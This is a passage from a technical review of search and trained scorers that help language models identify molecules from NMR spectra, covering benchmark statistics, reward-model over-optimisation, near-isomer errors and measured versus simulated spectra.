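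In the retrieval test, fragments retrieved with the trained scorer were part of the true molecule about 17 percentage points more often than those found from the language model's own description. But this test compares good retrieval with poor retrieval, not with no retrieval. Poor retrieval may itself lower accuracy, since accuracy also fell when the researchers retrieved too many fragments.

Zhuang and colleagues also credit the scorer with improving the model's self-critique. But the critique instructions printed in the paper don't include the score, and the rewriting step uses only the old answer and the critique. When the model revises ethyl acetate, for example, it isn't given the molecule's score of 0.40. After retrieval, the scorer can therefore help only by selecting among answers.

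The most useful missing experiment would be to have GPT-4o mini write eight independent answers with the same fragments and let the trained scorer choose one. If that reached 27%, the tree would be unnecessary. Any shortfall would show how much the search and revisions add. A second test could revise randomly chosen answers and use the scorer only for the final choice.

### How far to trust the differences

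With 216 puzzles, chance alone can move these results by several points. If the true success rate is *p*, the standard error of a measured rate is

√[ p(1 − p) / 216 ].

For K-MSE's 27.3% this is 3.0 percentage points. Combining the errors of two results shows how large each difference is compared with its own uncertainty:

| Comparison | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
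| Trained scorer or language model as scorer | 13.9 points | 3.6 |
| Trained scorer or language model for retrieval | 12.0 points | 3.1 |
| Single attempt with or without fragments | 7.4 points | 3.0 |
| K-MSE with or without drawing and formula | 6.5 points | 1.6 |
| Voting or K-MSE's search with a language model as scorer, both with fragments | 3.7 points | 1.1 |
| o1 with or without K-MSE | 4.6 points | 1.1 |

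The effects of the scorer, the retriever and the fragments are too large to be due to chance. The other effects are less certain, including voting's lead over the search, so the safer conclusion is that the search showed no advantage over voting when GPT-4o mini did the scoring.

This calculation assumes that the two versions attempted separate sets of puzzles, but they attempted the same ones. A better test would count the puzzles that only one version solved. On o1, K-MSE gained 10 molecules overall. If it solved 10 new ones and lost none, chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 500 times. If it solved 20 new ones and lost 10, chance would do so about once in 10 times. The paper doesn't report which case is closer to the truth.

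Majority voting may also have been at a disadvantage. Zhuang and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero and report no separate setting for voting. At zero, eight attempts at one puzzle should be nearly identical, so a vote would change little. Yet voting raised GPT-4o's score from 60 molecules to 75, so the attempts must have differed. Either the researchers used a higher temperature for voting, or the small variations that hosted models show even at zero were enough to change the result. If the temperature was zero, voting with more varied attempts might have done better than 17.1%.

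The number of retrieved fragments is another possible source of bias. The paper reports that one fragment worked best for GPT-4o mini and two for GPT-4o, and its main results use those settings. The researchers seem to have compared the settings on the same 216 puzzles they used for the main results, which would make the final scores slightly too favourable. The tests that remove or replace parts of K-MSE cover only GPT-4o mini. Nobody has published similar tests for GPT-4o, which gained even more from the method. All the results come from one benchmark.

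### How accurate a judge has to be

Tree search depends on its judge more than best-of-N does, because the judge's scores affect which answers the model writes as well as which one the system returns. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate the judge must be for tree search to help.

They had CodeLlama 13B, an open model for programming, write database queries and short programs that solve maths word problems. They then compared three methods:

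- **Re-ranking** chooses the best of five complete programs, so it is another name for best-of-N.
- **Iterative correction** revises the best program for up to ten rounds.
- **Tree search** builds a program piece by piece and stops once it has a complete one.

To simulate judges of different quality, the researchers scored each program by comparing its result with the right one, then reversed a fixed proportion of the scores at random.

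When the judge was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than the two simpler methods, re-ranking and iterative correction. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to overtake them. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the judge was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other two.

Real judges fell just short of this level. Chen and colleagues trained one to recognise correct database queries and showed it what each query returned when run. On the Spider dataset, it preferred the right query to a wrong one 88.5% of the time. Re-ranking with this judge got 70.3% of the questions right, and tree search got 67.5%. With a perfect judge, tree search did better than re-ranking, at 76.2% against 71.0%.

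Tree search with the trained judge missed 28 Spider questions that re-ranking solved. In 17 of them, the judge scored a wrong query above the right one, and in the other 11 the search ended before it found the right query.

The 90% figure has since become a rule of thumb. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists it as a requirement for Monte Carlo tree search. The correlation for K-MSE's scorer implies that the scorer picks the better of two candidates about 68% of the time, far below 90%.

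K-MSE may still work with a weaker judge. The 68% covers all pairs of candidates, including pairs of wrong molecules of nearly equal quality, and the scorer may be better at choosing the right molecule over a wrong one. Mistakes also do less harm in K-MSE because it keeps every complete molecule in the tree and can return any of them, whereas a search that commits to a bad first line of a program can't recover so easily. Even so, Chen and colleagues' results give good reason to suspect that simply re-ranking independent answers would preserve much of K-MSE's gain.

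### Search and re-ranking at equal cost

Search often looks better than it is because it uses more computation. On the MATH problems, Wang and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search reached 37.4% accuracy with about 59,000 tokens per problem, while a vote weighted by the scorer's ratings reached 37.2% with about 2,400.

In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) gave each method the same output-token budget and the same trained process reward model. The percentages below are averages over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

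| Correct answers | Re-ranking of repeated attempts | Ordinary tree search | Budget-aware tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hardest MATH problems | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hardest MATH problems | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, hardest MATH problems | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
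| Qwen3 32B, AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Re-ranking beat ordinary tree search in five of the six comparisons. This agrees with Cinquin and colleagues, who found no gain from tree search over best-of-8.

The budget-aware version did best throughout, though sometimes by less than a point. It explores widely at first, then concentrates on finishing promising solutions as the tokens run out. Among other changes, it multiplies the bonus for seldom-tried branches by the fraction of the budget left. In the earlier example from K-MSE's search, child A (value 0.5, bonus 1.00) lost to child B (value 0.3, bonus 1.38). With half the budget left, the bonuses would shrink to 0.50 and 0.69, and the search would return to A because its total would be 1.00 against B's 0.99.

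The judge limited all these methods. Miyamoto and colleagues report that its scores were often near the minimum or maximum, which makes it hard to rank two partly finished solutions. They had no suitable reward model for a set of physics problems, so they scored each step by the share of five completions that reached the known answer, as in Math-Shepherd. With these scores, ordinary tree search achieved 23.7% against 14.7% for repeated attempts with Qwen2.5, and 32.6% against 24.0% with Qwen3.

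The physics result shows what search can do with a reliable guide, but the comparison with repeated attempts isn't fair. The search used the correct answer to choose its branches, while repeated attempts gained nothing from it because a majority vote chose the final answer. The token count also appears to leave out the five completions used to score each step.

Equal token counts can hide other costs too. Wei and colleagues suggest estimating the total computation for a problem as

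2 × (size of language model × its tokens) + 2 × (size of scorer × its tokens) + cost of any checking programs,

where size means the number of parameters. Miyamoto and colleagues' reward model has 7 billion parameters, about as many as two of the language models it judged, so scoring could be a large part of the bill, unlike in K-MSE.

Tree search can also outperform best-of-32 with a similar number of tokens. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using a small Llama model and the same trained value model for both. In the Game of 24, best-of-32 solved 54.1% of the puzzles with about 2,500 tokens each, while tree search solved 84.3% with 2,000 to 4,000. On word problems, tree search raised the share solved only from 53.4% to 56.7% and used roughly twice as many tokens.

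Even in the Game of 24, where partial solutions are easy to judge, accuracy fell slightly, to 82.9%, when the researchers enlarged the search further. They found that the search kept returning to the same few branches. To fix this, they divided the trials in each round evenly among the candidates, dropped the worse half and repeated the process with the rest. With 24 trials and eight candidates, each candidate gets one trial in the first round, the best four then get two each, and the best two get four each. With this rule and some added randomness, enlarging the search no longer lowered accuracy.

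K-MSE's tree may have the opposite problem, too little variety. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) finds that the next steps a language model proposes from one point are often near-duplicates, and K-MSE generates its revisions at zero temperature. Sampling independent answers at a higher temperature might give the scorer more varied candidates.

*MedCoast* (2026) reports that tree search with a trained biomedical scorer beat majority voting across a range of token budgets. As with K-MSE, voting didn't use the scorer, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from the scorer.

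### Search with the test's own score as reward

In some chemical tasks, a search can use the same score that decides success. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, MolReAct, in *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization*. It starts with a molecule and applies up to five reactions to improve a property, such as its predicted activity against a protein. The program that predicts the property also grades the result, so the scores used in the search always match the benchmark's. A high score may still not mean that the molecule would work as a drug.

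A language model proposes up to ten reactions for each molecule. Li and colleagues kept the same source of proposals and compared four ways of choosing among them. The numbers are the average scores of the ten best molecules, with 1 as the maximum:

| Protein target | Random choice | Best next step | Monte Carlo tree search | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRD2 | 0.613 | 0.819 | 0.814 | 0.972 |
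| GSK3β | 0.305 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.710 |
| JNK3 | 0.262 | 0.413 | 0.461 | 0.527 |
| sEH | 0.632 | 0.682 | 0.716 | 0.874 |
| Average | 0.453 | 0.634 | 0.661 | 0.771 |

Choosing the next step with the best score raised the average by 0.181 over random choice, and tree search added only 0.027 more. So most of the improvement came from having a reliable score rather than from using it to plan ahead. A model trained with the same score as its reward did better than either method.

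The search was fairly basic, however. It ran 100 simulations from each starting molecule, while ten choices at each of five steps allow up to 100,000 sequences. After each newly tried reaction, it chose the remaining steps at random. Using a trained model to estimate which unfinished routes were promising might have improved the results more, though the model's estimates could be wrong.

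## Whether a trained scorer stays reliable under search and on real spectra

In MolReAct, the score that guided the search also measured success, so a higher score always meant a better result. K-MSE's scorer only estimates whether a molecule is correct, and it scores some wrong molecules highly. Because the search selects the highest-scoring answers, trying more answers makes it more likely to find one that the scorer has overrated. Over-optimisation occurs when selecting harder for a high score no longer improves the true quality of the answers, or makes it worse.

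### Stopping at the first accepted answer

Suppose a base model is right 1% of the time. A scorer accepts every right answer and wrongly accepts 2% of the wrong ones, and the search stops as soon as the scorer accepts something. The scorer rejects 98% of wrong answers, which sounds excellent. But wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

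0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 34%.

| Attempts allowed | Returns the right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 17.3% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 31.9% | 63.2% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 33.6% | 66.4% | 0.0% |

No amount of computation gets the success rate above 34%. A different model that was right 40% of the time would do better in a single attempt without a scorer.

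The results are worse when some puzzles are harder than others. Suppose the model is right half the time on 50 of 100 puzzles and never right on the rest. With the same scorer, 10 attempts per puzzle would give about 49 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Raising the limit to 100 attempts would increase the wrong answers to 44 without adding any right ones. The easy puzzles finish early, and most of the answers the scorer accepts after that are wrong.

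*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect in programming. The verifier was the set of tests supplied with each problem in two standard benchmarks, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which programs were correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

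Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Some did this so often that even unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed the ordinary tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even ignoring the cost of computation, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The best number varied a good deal, and with low penalties some models benefited from many more attempts.

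A similar limit applies to the formula check on MolPuzzle. When GPT-4o answered once and its answer had the required formula, the molecule was right 57% of the time. If GPT-4o tried again until the formula matched, its accuracy would probably be about 57% or lower, because the puzzles that need more attempts tend to be harder. OpenAI's o1 got 74.1% in one attempt.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

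A best-of-N system ranks its answers instead of stopping at the first acceptable one, and here quality can fall. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then used a small model to choose the best of N answers and checked the choice with the large one.

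As *n* grew, the large model's score rose at first and later fell. The curve followed

R = d (α − βd), where d = √[ ln n − (n − 1)/n ].

Here *d* measures how strong the selection is, α how useful the small model's scores are, and β how quickly its errors lower the true score as *d* grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, the true score is 0.80 for the best of 8 answers, peaks at 1.00 for about the best of 150, and drops to 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger scorers and more training data both gave better true scores, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

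The fall also suggests that the scorer's errors are not both independent of quality and normally distributed. If they were, harder selection would keep improving the answers, though more slowly than the scores suggested. The earlier estimate of the benefit of K-MSE's correlation of 0.53 assumed normal distributions, so it may be reasonable for eight candidates but can't be trusted for thousands.

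Later work has confirmed the pattern and looked for ways to avoid it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N suffers from over-optimisation when the number of samples is large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that few of the method's many variants address the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the performance of ordinary best-of-N shows the same rise and fall as the number of candidates grows, but a version that penalises answers unfamiliar to the reward model keeps improving. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the problem in robot control too, where larger values of N increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores.

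### Search that discards the right path

A process reward model can do damage earlier, by removing good partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent attempts that used no scorer. At each step, the search generated eight continuations of each path and kept the highest-scoring eighth of the continuations. Of the two scorers tested, one estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

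The table shows the percentage of competition problems that the search solved minus the percentage that independent attempts solved. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was right. The last column covers scorers and language models trained only on easier problems.

| Scorer and number of finished solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Hardest level, trained on easier ones |
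| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success, 1 solution | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Chance of success, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Correctness of steps, 1 solution | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Correctness of steps, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The scorers helped with one solution but did harm with 32, mostly on the harder problems that search is supposed to help with. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the first scorer. In 77% to 89% of them, the language model had written a workable partial solution, but the scorer had ranked it too low for the search to keep it.

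This comparison favors independent attempts, because picking the right answer out of the 32 without an answer key also requires a judge. Still, the results show that a search can discard right answers that independent attempts would have kept.

Even worse cases are possible in theory. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) constructs a problem in which all partial answers look equally good for the first two thirds of the steps. With *L* choices at each of *T* steps, the number of partial answers a search may have to visit grows in proportion to L^(2T/3). For two choices and 30 steps, that is on the order of 2^20, or about a million. Real scorers are rarely that uninformative, but one that can judge only nearly finished answers gives a search little help at the start.

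### Near-isomers

The mistakes that matter most for K-MSE are probably near-isomers, molecules with the right formula and almost the right arrangement of atoms. Its scorer was trained by comparing each molecule with others in a random batch, which would seldom include a near-isomer. But the search produces many of them, because the language model has the formula and keeps adjusting its answer to fit the spectra.

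Isomers make up a growing share of the errors as the base model improves. The numbers below follow from the exact-match and formula scores that Zhuang and colleagues report for K-MSE, and rounding could shift some of them by one:

| Base model | Wrong final answers | Wrong, but with the right formula | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 192 | 7 | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 157 | 30 | 19% |
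| GPT-4o | 91 | 29 | 32% |
| o1 | 46 | 29 | 63% |

A scorer trained mainly on easy comparisons is therefore likely to be weakest on the hard ones, where strong models most need it. This is an inference, because nobody has published the scorer's accuracy on isomers. Fang and Wang observed that it can reward wrong isomers with similar NMR signals, which supports this inference.

A fairly simple test would settle whether this inference is right. A program could take molecules the scorer hasn't seen, generate isomers of each by moving one group or one atom, and count how often the scorer ranks the true molecule above an isomer. It could then repeat the count with random molecules in place of the isomers. If the inference is right, the scorer will do much worse on the isomers.

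Even a modest weakness in the scorer would matter in a long search. Suppose it ranks the true molecule above any one near-isomer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would then rank the true molecule first 48% of the time against seven near-isomers, but only 4% of the time against thirty.

K-MSE hasn't shown such a decline so far. Zhuang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more search cycles, though the gains shrank, and after 16 cycles Fang and Wang still saw a large gain over a single attempt. These searches are tiny compared with Gao and colleagues' 60,000 answers. Running K-MSE for several hundred cycles would show whether the reward keeps rising after the molecules stop improving.

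Another chemical system has already shown a decline. In *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation*, Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write molecules from proton and carbon NMR spectra without being given a formula. A second part of the model predicts which of 2,826 small fragments the molecule contains. They tried two ways of ranking the candidates: by how well they matched the predicted fragments, and by the probability the generating part gave them.

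| Number of candidates | Right molecule among them | Ranked first by fragments | Ranked first by the generator's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38.9% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| 5 | 53.1% | 42.2% | 47.0% |
| 10 | 57.9% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 15 | 60.4% | 40.0% | 48.3% |
| 30 | 64.3% | 37.9% | 48.6% |

With 30 candidates, ranking by fragments was worse than taking the model's first answer, although the right molecule was among the candidates far more often. Hu and colleagues explain that a larger pool contains more wrong molecules whose fragments match the prediction better than the right molecule's. Ranking by the generator's own probability didn't have this problem, at least up to 30 candidates. So in chemistry, over-optimisation can begin with quite few candidates, depending on the score used.

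### When proposer and scorer use the same evidence

K-MSE's language model receives the NMR data, and its critic checks each answer against them. The scorer then judges the result using the same data. If a wrong molecule has already passed the critic's check, the scorer may be less likely to catch the error than if it used different data.

Suppose one proposed molecule in ten is right, and an NMR-based scorer accepts 90% of right molecules and 10% of randomly chosen wrong ones. If the wrong proposals were random, half of the accepted molecules would be right. But if the language model had already fitted its proposals to the NMR data, the same scorer might accept 60% of the wrong ones, and only 14% of the accepted molecules would be right.

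How much this matters depends on how well the proposer reads the spectrum. GPT-4o mini reads spectra badly, so a scorer that reads them better can catch many of its mistakes. MACROS's drafting model reads NMR data well, and NMR similarity was less useful than infrared similarity for judging its drafts.

Xue and colleagues also added noise to each kind of spectrum. Noise in the NMR data harmed both the drafts and the final answers, while noise in the infrared spectrum harmed only the checking stage. But leaving out the infrared spectrum reduced accuracy only slightly, so a second kind of evidence may not help much. Nobody has tested whether adding the infrared spectrum to K-MSE's scorer would help.

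### From simulated spectra to measured ones

K-MSE's scorer was trained only on simulated spectra, which contain the signals of one pure molecule. A measured spectrum usually contains other signals too. Chemists often dissolve a sample in deuterated chloroform, which adds a proton signal near 7.26 ppm and carbon signals near 77 ppm. A little ethyl acetate left over from purifying methyl propanoate would add proton signals at 1.25, 2.05 and 4.12 ppm, and ethyl acetate is the wrong isomer. In larger molecules, signals also overlap, which can make it impossible to count the lines in each signal or tell how many hydrogens produced it.

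Hu and colleagues tested their own model on both simulated and measured spectra. On simulated spectra, its first 15 answers included the right molecule 60.4% of the time. They then collected 100 measured spectra from a public database, corrected the baselines and removed the reference signals, but left in the solvent and impurity peaks. On the 25 measured spectra reserved for testing, accuracy was 0.0%.

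Further training on just 50 measured spectra raised it to 21.5%, with almost no loss on the simulated ones. That is only about five molecules out of 25, and the researchers seem to have used the same 25 to choose how much of the model to retrain. The figure may therefore be a little high, but the fall to zero is hard to dismiss.

MACROS had already trained on measured spectra, and it lost less. Its answers had an average similarity to the true molecule of 0.88 on simulated spectra of molecules from patents. On measured spectra, the averages after its cycle of checking and revision were:

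| Source of measured spectra | Before further training | After training on similar molecules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural products | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Published literature | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Metabolites | 0.59 | 0.82 |

The measured sets also had no infrared spectra and came from different kinds of molecules, so simulation isn't the only difference between these tests. Still, both studies suggest that a fairly small amount of suitable data can recover much of the lost accuracy.

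Most of this evidence concerns models that propose molecules. K-MSE's scorer might lose less accuracy on real spectra, because it receives a clean list of signals instead of a raw spectrum and only has to compare molecules. But someone has to make that list, and if they include a solvent peak by mistake, the scorer would treat it as a signal from an extra atom. Adding one such peak to each MolPuzzle spectrum and rescoring the same candidates would show how easily the ranking changes.

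### A benchmark of verifiers in four sciences

Applying a verifier to a new field can also give it inputs unlike its training data. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, tested verifiers on answers to university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The language model QwQ-32B wrote the answers, and experts marked whether each agreed with a reference answer.

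The verifiers also had the reference answer, so they only had to check whether an answer matched it, for example by recognising that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" mean the same thing. This is much easier than judging a molecule from its spectrum.

Li and colleagues report accuracy and also recall, which is the share of right answers that a verifier accepts. The share of wrong answers it accepts matters more for over-optimisation. We can calculate that share from their percentages, which are consistent with 362 right answers to 999 mathematics questions and 343 right answers to 995 chemistry questions. The table compares xVerify 8B, a verifier trained for this task, with Qwen3 14B, a general model. Both read the full answer and could reason at length.

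| | xVerify 8B, mathematics | Qwen3 14B, mathematics | xVerify 8B, chemistry | Qwen3 14B, chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Right answers accepted | 55.8% | 80.1% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4% | 12% | 4% | 9% |

The trained verifier was clearly better than the general model in chemistry. In mathematics it was less accurate and rejected almost half of the right answers, but it might still guide a search better. When it accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of about 15, compared with about 7 for the general model. A search can try again after rejecting a right answer, but it stops once it accepts a wrong one.

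The paper concludes that trained verifiers are the most accurate and that verifiers transfer poorly between fields. The first claim is too broad, because across all four fields Qwen3 14B was right 91.1% of the time in this setting, slightly more than any trained verifier. The evidence on transfer is indirect, because nobody trained a verifier on one field and tested it on another. A verifier's results differed greatly between fields, but that may be because mathematical answers are harder to match.

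The results for general models also depended on how the researchers ran them. Qwen2.5 7B accepted 92.0% of the correct mathematical answers when it had to reply in a few words, but 47.5% when it could write more.

### Making a scorer harder to fool

Adding near-isomers to K-MSE's mismatched pairs, a technique known as using hard negatives, would take little extra work. A program can generate the isomers and pair them with the true molecule's existing spectrum. The wrong molecules that scored highest in earlier searches would also be useful examples. The argument for adding isomers is based on how contrastive training works, since no experiment has yet compared K-MSE's scorer trained with and without them.

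Several scorers may be safer than one if they make different mistakes. In the example at the start, a scorer accepted 2% of wrong answers, and only 34% of the answers it accepted were right. If a second scorer had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent, 96% of the answers that both accepted would be right. If the second scorer instead accepted half of the wrong answers that the first had accepted, only 50% would be right.

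Two copies of K-MSE's scorer trained on the same simulated spectra would probably share many mistakes, so it would be better to combine one copy with a scorer that uses infrared data. Outside chemistry, *Whether or Where?* (2026) reports that combining reward models can reduce some kinds of over-optimisation, but not all.

Soft best-of-N also helps somewhat. It picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. A common version weights each answer by exp(β × score), so with β = 10, a choice between molecules scoring 0.60 and 0.55 would pick the first 62% of the time. In the robot experiments, moderate values of β gave better outcomes than always taking the top-scoring answer, but no single value was best for both safety and success. A chemist who wants one answer may also dislike a method that sometimes returns a lower-scoring one.

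Using exact checks alongside the score is easier to defend. Wei and colleagues suggest supplementing learned rewards with rules that are sound by construction. In K-MSE, if a final answer has the wrong formula, a program could replace it with the best-scoring molecule in the tree that has the right one, where one exists. With GPT-4o, the roughly 29 wrong answers that are isomers of the correct molecule would still pass, because they have the right formula.

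For those, the system could report more than one candidate when the leading scores are close. If methyl propanoate scored 0.60 and ethyl acetate 0.59, it could report both and let a chemist check the CH2 signal. In Hu and colleagues' results with 15 candidates, the better ranking put the right molecule first 48.3% of the time, but the molecule was somewhere on the list 60.4% of the time.

Abstaining when scores are close would require a threshold set on measured spectra, since scores may behave differently on simulated ones. Abstaining also can't catch a wrong molecule that scores far above the alternatives, and a long search is especially likely to find one.

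## Whether stronger language models make the scorer unnecessary

Much of the evidence for trained scorers comes from language models that are now old. GPT-4o mini, whose scores for its own molecules were almost worthless, dates from 2024. Some expect better models to learn the chemistry that a scorer supplies and judge their own answers well enough not to need one. General training might be enough, or developers might train models specifically to judge their own answers, as DeepSeek did with mathematical proofs. Others predict that chemists will move on to harder molecules, where models again lack the knowledge to judge their answers and an outside scorer remains useful.

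### A gain that shrank from 30 points to 5

K-MSE raised exact matches by 30.0 percentage points with GPT-4o but by only 4.6 with o1. The smaller gain fits the first prediction, but the gain would also shrink if the scorer were just as useful and MolPuzzle had become too easy. A model that solves 74.1% of the puzzles unaided can gain at most 25.9 points.

With GPT-4o, K-MSE eliminated 42% of the errors. The same rate would have raised o1's score by about 11 points. If o1 had already caught every error that the scorer could catch, the gain would have been close to zero. The actual gain was between these two figures, and the shorter search used with o1 could explain why it was below 11 points.

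Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with a higher score than o1, but Fang and Wang's longer run of K-MSE still removed about half of its errors. This counts against the first prediction, although some of the improvement may have come from the fragment descriptions and the extra attempts.

### Accuracy and confidence on MolQuest

MolQuest, released in March 2026, leaves much more room for improvement. Its 530 molecules have masses between 150 and 500, compared with 88 for methyl propanoate. Han and colleagues tested twelve models in two ways. In one, the model received all the data at once. In the other, it requested measurements from 14 simulated instruments and decided when to stop. The model also stated its confidence in its answer.

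| | Right, all data at once | Right, data on request | Right formula, all data at once | Calibration error, all data at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 48.3% | 90.6% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.1% | 51.5% | 85.5% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 22.1% | 71.6% | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5% | 25.7% | 56.3% | 15.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.6% | 11.3% | 75.1% | 30.1% |
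| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 20.4% | 16.6% | 81.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.5% | 18.1% | 42.3% | 34.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.6% | 11.5% | 23.0% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.8% | 7.4% | 16.4% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.7% | 11.3% | 16.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 4.7% | 15.3% | 13.7% | 57.8% |

The formula column seems to include only answers that a program could read as molecules. If so, about 73% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors had the right formula, so a formula check would miss most of them, as it would with o1 on MolPuzzle. Some of these errors may have the right bonds but the wrong three-dimensional arrangement, which routine NMR often can't determine.

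Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. Suppose a model is 90% confident in ten answers and gets six right, a gap of 30 points. It is 50% confident in ten others and gets four right, a gap of 10 points. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap:

√[ (0.30² + 0.10²) / 2 ] = 0.22, or 22%.

Qwen3 Max was right 4.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 57.8%, so it must have been very overconfident. But models that answer more accurately evidently aren't always better at assessing their own answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, although both Gemini 3 models were right far more often.

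A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model can pick out its right answers. A model that was 28% confident in every answer, and right 28% of the time, would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help it choose between candidate answers such as ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate.

Deciding when to stop collecting data also takes self-judgement. GPT-5.2 averaged fewer than four rounds, and Han and colleagues say it often answered before it had enough NMR data. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged almost six and kept collecting data it couldn't use.

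The researchers had also used language models to extract the data from papers, and had to correct several kinds of chemical mistake. The models:

- failed to notice when hydrogens in OH and acid groups were missing from the NMR data
- miscounted atoms in SMILES
- flagged valid peaks as errors because of small, acceptable differences in shift
- confused a molecule's mass with that of the ion the instrument detects, which often carries an extra hydrogen or sodium (for methyl propanoate, 89 or 111 instead of 88)

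A model that judged its own molecules this way would reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

Newer models have replaced all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the table. The GPT-6 series replaced GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and its successors replaced Opus 4.5, and Gemini 4 replaced Gemini 3.

### What newer models know about spectra

Skill with spectra hasn't always risen with general ability. Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence* reports that GPT-5 solved 3 of 50 problems with two-dimensional NMR data, no more than the older o3-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10.

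More recent results are better. *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.7 done for Anthropic, which makes the model. On 20 molecules from recent chemistry preprints, the model's average error was 0.079 ppm for proton shifts, the lowest of any tool tested. For carbon shifts it was 1.37 ppm, compared with 1.48 ppm for MestReNova, a standard commercial program.

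This accuracy is more than enough to distinguish methyl propanoate from ethyl acetate. It is good evidence for the first prediction, since checking a candidate mostly consists of predicting its shifts.

Opus 4.7 also worked out the structures of 15 other molecules from routine NMR data and an exact mass, with three attempts at each. It found all eight simpler ones on every attempt. For the seven more complex ones, Kamber also supplied the starting material of the reaction, because the model needed it. It then found four on every attempt and the other three on two attempts out of three. It could suggest up to three structures per attempt, which made the task easier than naming a single structure.

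The starting material is extra evidence that no judge can extract from the spectrum. Hu, Tubb and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation*, measured how much such evidence can help a specialised model. With NMR data alone, the model's first answer was right for 38.9% of molecules. This rose to 85.4% when the model also received the molecules that would react to form the target in one step.

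Those reactants narrow down the answer considerably. A version of the model given only the reactants included the right molecule among 15 answers about 86% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the version given both the reactants and the spectrum. The researchers also found the reactants by working backwards from the known answer, whereas a chemist whose reaction went wrong may have made something unexpected. But reactants that had almost nothing in common with the target did little harm, with accuracy over 15 answers less than three percentage points below that of the NMR-only model.

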